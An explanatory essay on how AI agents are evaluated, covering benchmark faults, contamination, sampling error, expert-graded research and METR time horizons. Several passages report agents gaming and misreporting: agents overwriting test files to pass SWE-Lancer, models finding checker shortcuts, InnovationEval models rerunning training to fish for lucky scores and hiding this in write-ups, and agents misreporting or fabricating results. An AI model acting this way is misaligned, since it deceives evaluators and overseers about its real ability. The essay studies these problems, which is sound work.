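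Science tasks can also be faulty because their answer keys depend on choices the agent is never told about. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 12 faults in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, although nine subject experts had helped to validate the benchmark. In one task, the instructions specified a file of heart recordings to analyse, but the reference solution used a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the checker searched the list for drug names.

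One reference solution in BixBench left out two samples, although the task didn't tell the agent to do so. All five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors noticed the omission. The experts who had reviewed that part of BixBench, revising 17 of 50 tasks, had missed it. However, all five models missed an ambiguous definition of a ratio that the experts had corrected. Some failures on such a benchmark may come from hidden choices rather than poor scientific judgment, so a low score is hard to interpret without checking how many do.

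### Passing without doing the task

Agents can pass some benchmarks' checks without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, could overwrite the test files and so score 100% without completing any jobs.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured how common such loopholes are. The researchers told three models, which were not shown the checkers' code, to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. A language model then sorted the passing runs into honest solutions and shortcuts. The three models found a shortcut in 409 tasks, or 22%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and confirmed them all.

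That figure is the share of tasks on which an agent can cheat when told to, and agents may do so far less often in ordinary runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures how often agents cheat in practice. It adds two kinds of shortcut, a hidden solution and readable test files, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records whether an agent opens them. Every recorded case is real, but the method misses any other shortcut, so its rates are a lower bound.

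Designers can close loopholes by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach and trying to cheat their own checker before release, but they will still miss tricks that nobody tried. Published logs let outsiders see how an agent passed, and also help explain failures by agents that didn't cheat. On eight benchmarks, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' auditor flagged 8.5% more tasks with major faults when it could read past runs as well as the task files. But somebody has to read the logs, and publishing logs of successful runs puts solutions online, where the developers of later models may collect them as training data.

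### Published solutions

Contamination occurs when a model has been trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers. It can make an agent seem good at planning or debugging when the model is partly recalling what it saw in training. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its bug reports and fixes come from public projects, and OpenAI gave contamination as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* describes a study in which o3-mini did worse on bug reports from outside the benchmark. Memorization could explain this result, but the outside reports could also have been harder.

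The usual remedy is to keep tasks secret or to keep writing new ones. New tasks are expensive when each takes an expert days to write, and they can have the same faults as the old ones. Secret tasks are hard for outsiders to audit, which matters because public reports and earlier outside audits had already identified about half of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A public benchmark can still remove tasks once their answers leak, as Terminal-Bench did when it dropped two from version 4.0.

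### Hardware, time and tokens

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how much computing resources can affect a score. The company ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the agent's memory and processing power limits. Between the strictest limits and none, the score rose by 6 points and the share of runs that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

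Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. The score hardly changed as resources rose to three times the recommended amount, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use methods that were impossible on a smaller machine. On one statistics task, some models installed several large software packages, which used up a small machine's memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. Raising the resource limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use efficient methods to agents that make good use of a large machine.

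Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. It advises readers to distrust leads of under 3 points unless they know that the agents ran on the same setup. It also recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and killing the run only at a higher limit, with both levels chosen so that agents score about the same at either one.

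Time limits can matter more than hardware. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a time-out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when runs were allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mainly helped the models work faster, but the standard scores alone could have been mistaken for evidence that it helped them plan or debug better.

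Smaller models solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off at a lower share than the larger ones. At the longest limit few runs timed out, except with the small Qwen 3.5 models, so most of the remaining failures had another cause. Those failures are better evidence about ability than the ones at the standard limit.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the best models rarely run out of time. But with such a generous limit, readers can't tell from the score how many tokens a model needed. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes hit the time limit or the cap on the length of its output. Evaluators can report scores at several budgets, as Buchanan and colleagues do, but users still have to decide which budget is closest to their own.

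### Sampling error

Even a faultless benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks it represents. If an agent scores p on n independent tasks, the standard error of the score is approximately

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this. An agent that solves 4 of 20 tasks scores 20%, with a standard error of 0.089 and a margin of about 17 points. Its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 37%. A score of 30% on 46 tasks, the size of the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, has a margin of about 13 points. The formula is crude for samples this small, and a more accurate method (the Wilson interval) gives 8% to 42% for the first agent. That doesn't help anyone who wants to compare it with an agent that scored 30%.

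Larger benchmarks have the same problem at the top of their leaderboards. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared agents ranked next to each other on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 24 of 25 pairs, the difference was small enough to be noise.

An agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. The score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. It still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of each token least random. An improvement of 2 or 3 points measured from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

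Repeating each task k times reduces only part of the error. The variance of the average score is

( B + W/k ) / n

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink W/k, but only more tasks reduce the contribution of B.

### ThinkingBox: checking the records over twenty runs

Microsoft's ThinkingBox combines repeated runs with a check of the system's final state. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a hotel guest it has added a request for a quiet room, but leaves the booking's special-requests field empty.

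The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and office support. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works with databases that the software resets before every attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the grade as a product of checks, each worth 0 or 1:

V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

A run fails if any check fails. The checks cover what should have changed and what should not have, so an agent fails if it refunds the right order but also alters somebody else's. Any sequence of steps that produces the right records passes, though 30 tasks also check the agent's last message. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* adds that technical breakdowns are counted separately from failures, which avoids one of the problems that Anthropic found.

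Li, Ko and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, about 9 points lower, but solved 17.6% of tasks all 20 times, about 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% all 20 times.

Running each task 20 times made the average score only slightly more precise. Claude Opus 5's average had a standard error of 1.9 points, and by the formula above it would have been about 2.1 with a single run per task. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, so even after more than 10,000 runs of each model, it is unclear which is better on average.

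The reliability of a final-state check also depends on the conditions it tests. The *Veritas* audit covered 146 tasks from τ²-bench, which compares databases much as its predecessor, τ-bench, does. In 33 tasks, the checker accepted a nearly correct result, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. In another 24, the database comparison passed the agent that did nothing. A state check can also miss harmful actions along the way if they leave no trace in the records it compares.

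The final state also doesn't show why a run failed. Li, Ko and colleagues sorted the failures using fixed rules based on the logs, and put 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures under "tool usage". That label covers malformed calls, failed lookups that the agent didn't recover from, and failed lookups that it treated as successful. Only the last two concern recovery. The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than many real ones, because they cooperate and never change their minds. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can revise its plan when the customer wants something else.

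## Open-ended research judged by experts

ThinkingBox can check a hotel booking because its designers know what the finished record should contain. Nobody can write such a check for an open research question, because the test writer doesn't know the answer.

In open-ended research, the agent must also choose what to try, decide when to abandon it, and judge whether the results amount to a finding. When an agent repairs the microscope program, by contrast, the instruction sets the goal, and a crash shows that something is still wrong. Feedback from experiments is harder to interpret. If an experiment shows no effect, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the test may have been too small. Researchers who study how agents make these decisions therefore rely on experts who can examine the whole piece of work.

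### Three tests of independent work

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, is still close to an ordinary benchmark. Agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their improvement over a strong existing method with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars.

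On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and some of the gain came from outside the method. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and that remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. According to Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so unless Epoch had special access, that score may understate what the model could do.

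In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without setting a numerical target. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can control the traits of its "persona". The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' paper on personas got a 2 and their paper on the alarm got a 1, both clear rejections.

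The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers objected to the research itself. In the persona paper, the agent had picked five traits by hand and gave little justification for its small training set. In the alarm paper, the reviewer found almost nothing new. The alarm also worked much less well on real changes in the data than on artificial ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5.

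Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders check the work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

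A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between rounds, the update from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%.

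No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. They also warn that, as with partial credit for the microscope program, a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. Work that fails the standard can still save people time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

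### Abandoning an idea

Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' initial ideas, but narrowed them down very quickly. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tested the first, saw some positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents relied on small experiments with hand-picked or artificial data.

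A negative result from a small experiment is weak evidence. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is still

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24

so the agent has learned very little. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to 4%, and abandoning the idea would make sense.

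Kirgis and colleagues can't show that any of the rejected ideas would have worked, but InnovationEval includes a case where the idea was known to be good. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch finished its write-up. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The method had worked for its inventors, so a faulty implementation or a weak test is the more likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but did not match the original. Owen and Bye conclude that models are still limited by their ability to carry out ideas, as well as their ability to come up with them. In Epoch's office tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would give them little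 reason to revise it.

Criticism didn't help the agents change course either. Kirgis and colleagues gave them an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and access to three outside reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, the AI reviews listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and most gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. An agent could have concluded that its paper needed only a few more repairs.

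On a smaller scale, the agents did check and revise their work. When a replication briefly seemed to reverse the alarm paper's main result, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught every case. The weakness was in reconsidering the whole project. (Ríos-García and colleagues study a related problem, how agents revise their beliefs when the evidence changes.)

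Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became locked into an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. To test whether the scaffold caused the failures, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, but it found a real dataset to test on. It also managed its budget badly, but by spending all $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the two Opus agents finished with more than half of theirs unspent.

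### Deciding what counts as a finding

In one of Epoch's office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As with the misread column in the mouse experiment, the code ran and the numbers were real, but the agent misinterpreted them.

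The alarm agent made a different mistake. After a handful of signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal could work better than ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

In InnovationEval, the agents made their results look better than they were. Both models struggled to improve their methods and resorted to repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. For example, if a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups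 also described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents' logs and code and found no significant cases. Their agents started with more attractive claims but withdrew them when the evidence was negative. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, and in the alarm project it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The behaviour may have differed because a lucky run directly raises a numerical score, while a reviewer can ask how the agent got the result. But the instructions and scaffolds also differed, and Sol did the alarm project only once.

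### How far to trust expert grades

Expert grading lets evaluators test decisions that a fixed answer key can't cover. The original authors are unusually well qualified to grade because they had worked on the same question for months and could tell a poor method from one that was merely different. Using unpublished papers also keeps the answers out of the training data, but only temporarily. For example, while working on InnovationEval, GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", a name Epoch had not given it.

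The usual alternative is blind peer review, which is less reliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four research attempts with earlier models, is more informative because it covers the three that failed as well as the one that led to a paper accepted at a conference for AI-written research.

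AI reviewers are cheaper but miss important faults. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* found that an AI reviewer from Stanford was inadequate, partly because agents had fabricated results. The same tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

The experts may have been biased, however. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They are also co-authors of the study, whose core team is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The scores were so low, and the objections so specific, that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, but it could matter for a borderline paper. A study could reduce this bias by having other experts grade the agent's paper alongside human papers on the same question, without telling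 them which is which. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so outsiders can judge some of the evidence themselves.

Small samples are a more serious problem. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. The agents failed in consistent ways across five runs, including two pilots and the repeat with Codex, which is stronger evidence than the two rejections alone. InnovationEval compares agents with only one human invention, and the office tasks come from a single employer. A larger sample of a hundred questions, at $3,000 each, would cost up to $300,000 in model use alone, and each paper takes an expert days to review. Newer models would probably be available by the time the grades were in, and METR has found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

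### Research with a checkable result

In mathematics, AI agents have recently done far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with definite answers, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer program check every step.

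A proof checker takes over much of the work that went wrong in the AI research projects. It rejects an invalid step however convincing the write-up, and it usually shows where the problem is. The agent is also given a fixed statement to prove, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as a finding. Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof, so formalizing it mainly tests long, accurate execution. Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of planning, because the agent has to find an approach that works where nobody has yet succeeded. The rejected papers therefore don't prove that agents can't plan or have original ideas. But mathematics differs from machine-learning research in many other ways, such as having no random noise, so the comparison can't show how much the checker contributes.

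*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers a closer comparison from within AI research, using Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the two rejected papers. Its agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, and public benchmarks measured their success. The agents' best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

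InnovationEval also had a measurable goal and its agents failed, so a measurable goal is not enough. One difference is the human standard, since beating a researcher's eight-hour attempt is much easier than matching a method good enough to publish. Novelty may be another. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a range of models on research tasks with a measurable goal and found large differences in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning entries all resembled ones already in the literature.

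## How success falls as tasks get longer

Studies of open-ended research usually cover only a few projects. Researchers can collect far more data by giving agents many tasks of different lengths and plotting the share they complete against task length. This share usually falls as tasks get longer. The shape of the curve may also be evidence of how mistakes build up and whether agents repair them, although several explanations fit the same curve.

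### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known summary of such a curve. METR first pays software engineers to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Engineers typically make about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

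METR then runs each agent about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln( P(t) / (1 − P(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

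T50 = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

T80 = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

For example, an agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

Time horizons are measured in minutes of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. An agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it all day and fail.

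### The November 2026 update

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports the original finding that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (4.3 months). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

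The 27-hour figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to about 75 hours by late November. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The harder tasks probably explain much of the gap, but the February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

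The update also included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results from an MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

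Training may be one reason for this weakness. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In its first horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR similarly noticed that agents struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

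### Objections and replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unlike most real work, and METR acknowledges this. A program scores them, their environments don't change unless the agent acts, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. This last difference matters especially for measuring recovery, because an agent that can easily undo an error may look more robust than it would be at work. In the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

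METR has responded by measuring horizons in other domains and limiting its claims. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon of 27 hours on software tasks therefore doesn't imply a similar horizon for office or laboratory work.

Even within software, benchmark success overstates how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-based estimates of the 80% time horizon were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. However, Naam extrapolated the METR-based estimates from a general index of capabilities,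 which may account for some of the difference.

Witkin mainly objects to the human times. METR recruited most of the engineers through its own professional network, paid them by the hour and had about three successful timings per task. The engineers also lacked context. On tasks from METR's own code, the people who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, but argues that the trend would hold even if all the times were wrong by a factor of ten.

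That reply holds only if the errors are about the same at every task length. Witkin suspects that experts save proportionally more time on long tasks, which would make the true growth slower. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several possible errors in the timings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The analysis could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time. For now, the timing problems cast more doubt on the exact horizons than on the trend.

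Long tasks are also scarce. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five. Adding long tasks lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least once, which left too few failures to estimate its horizon precisely. METR says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and advises readers to ignore leads of 10% or 20%. The November update added new tasks partly to address the shortage of long ones.

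The same proportional increase on METR's scale may not always represent the same amount of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for agents. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will get steadily harder with length.

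### How errors compound

The simplest explanation for a falling curve is that each extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened on the others. As with pass^k, the chances multiply, so the chance of getting all n steps right is

P = p^n

With a 1% error rate per step, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. For a 200-step task the probability is 13%, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

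Now suppose the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they spoil the result. Each step then causes a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

At the same 1% error rate, success over 100 steps rises to 61% if the agent repairs half its errors, and to 90% if it repairs nine in ten. The task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from 69 steps with no repairs to about 140 with half repaired and 690 with nine in ten repaired. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% would double that length, as does raising it from zero to 50%.

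The formula depends only on the rate of errors that the agent never repairs. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps and doesn't repair it therefore has the same success curve as an agent that makes ten and repairs nine. Like a single pass, a full success curve can't show how much of an agent's success comes from repairing errors rather than avoiding them.

Real tasks break most of the formula's assumptions. In the mouse experiment, opening the sample sheet is much easier than interpreting its labels, so the steps don't share one error rate. Errors also depend on one another, and those left in the agent's context can make later ones more likely. Some steps are optional, and a failed method may have a good substitute. Repairs become harder with time because the agent has to redo more of its work. The number of steps isn't fixed either, since checking and repairing add more.

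Some of these departures can make the formula too pessimistic. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs have none, so success on long tasks can be higher than p^n for the same average error rate.

### Reliability decay and meltdowns

The drop in success also depends on the kind of work. In 2026, researchers ran ten models on 396 tasks, divided into four bands of length and three domains, for a total of 23,392 episodes, or runs. They used four measures:

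- The reliability decay curve plots how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts as tasks get longer.
- The variance amplification factor is how much more the results vary on long tasks than on short ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.
- The meltdown onset point is the point in a run at which the agent's behaviour breaks down.

In software engineering, the graceful degradation score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Agents may recover better when working with documents, but the difference could also come from how the tasks divide into parts. An agent that reads each invoice correctly 72% of the time will earn about 72% partial credit on a batch of 10 or a batch of 100, although its chance of getting the whole batch right falls almost to zero. In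 a program, by contrast, one faulty part can break the others. Cotra makes a similar point about human work, that an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is really a hundred very short tasks.

The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. The researchers attribute this to ambitious plans that sometimes spiral out of control. A low meltdown rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a weaker agent might never get far enough into such a plan for it to go wrong. Results also varied more for stronger models, partly because an agent that always fails has no variation, and variation is greatest at a 50% success rate. On long tasks, ranking the models by reliability gave a considerably different order from ranking them by capability. Adding memory to the scaffold made all ten models worse at long tasks.

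### The half-life model

To apply the idea of compounding errors to METR's data, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human work. In Ord's model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate, λ. The probability of getting through a task of t minutes is then

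S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting this to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / λ, or 0.693/λ. This is the agent's half-life, as for a radioactive substance. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln 0.8 / λ, or 0.223/λ. When we divide one by the other, λ cancels:

T80 / T50 = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.322

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's logistic curve doesn't fix these ratios, because β can differ between agents, so pairs of METR's estimates can test the prediction. Ord gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, lists the pairs for o3 and GPT-5. The pair for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's first estimate, before it lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

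| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | METR's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 | 280 | 63 | 0.07 |

All four 80% horizons are shorter than predicted. Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise, and the same could be true of o3 and GPT-5. But all the misses are in the same direction. METR's first horizon paper also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. The models attempted many of the same tasks, so these results are not independent.

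Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The predicted ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.322^(1/k). When k is 0.6, this is 0.15, which is closer to the GPT-5 result.

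A falling hazard might be a sign of recovery, if agents catch more of their mistakes once they understand a task. People's success rates fell even more slowly than agents' on long tasks, and Ord suggested in 2025 that this might be because people are better at correcting failed subtasks. But the human data combine people of different abilities, which can produce the same pattern.

Horizons at very high reliability are even harder to estimate. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore cannot use these curves to decide how long a task to give it.

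*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the curve without modeling individual steps. It treats a task like an opponent in chess, with a difficulty rating that rises with the task's length. In the simplest version, an agent of strength A succeeds at a task of length t with probability A/(A + t), so its 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon. This fits the data about as well as a constant hazard rate does, without any assumption about errors or repairs.

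### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent never makes errors on half of its tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the rest. Its average success rate is 57% on tasks of 100 steps and 51% on tasks of 200. An agent that gets through the first 100 steps therefore appears to have a 90% chance of getting through the next 100, even though the error rate hasn't changed on either kind of task. This happens because most attempts at the hard tasks fail in the first 100 steps, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks.

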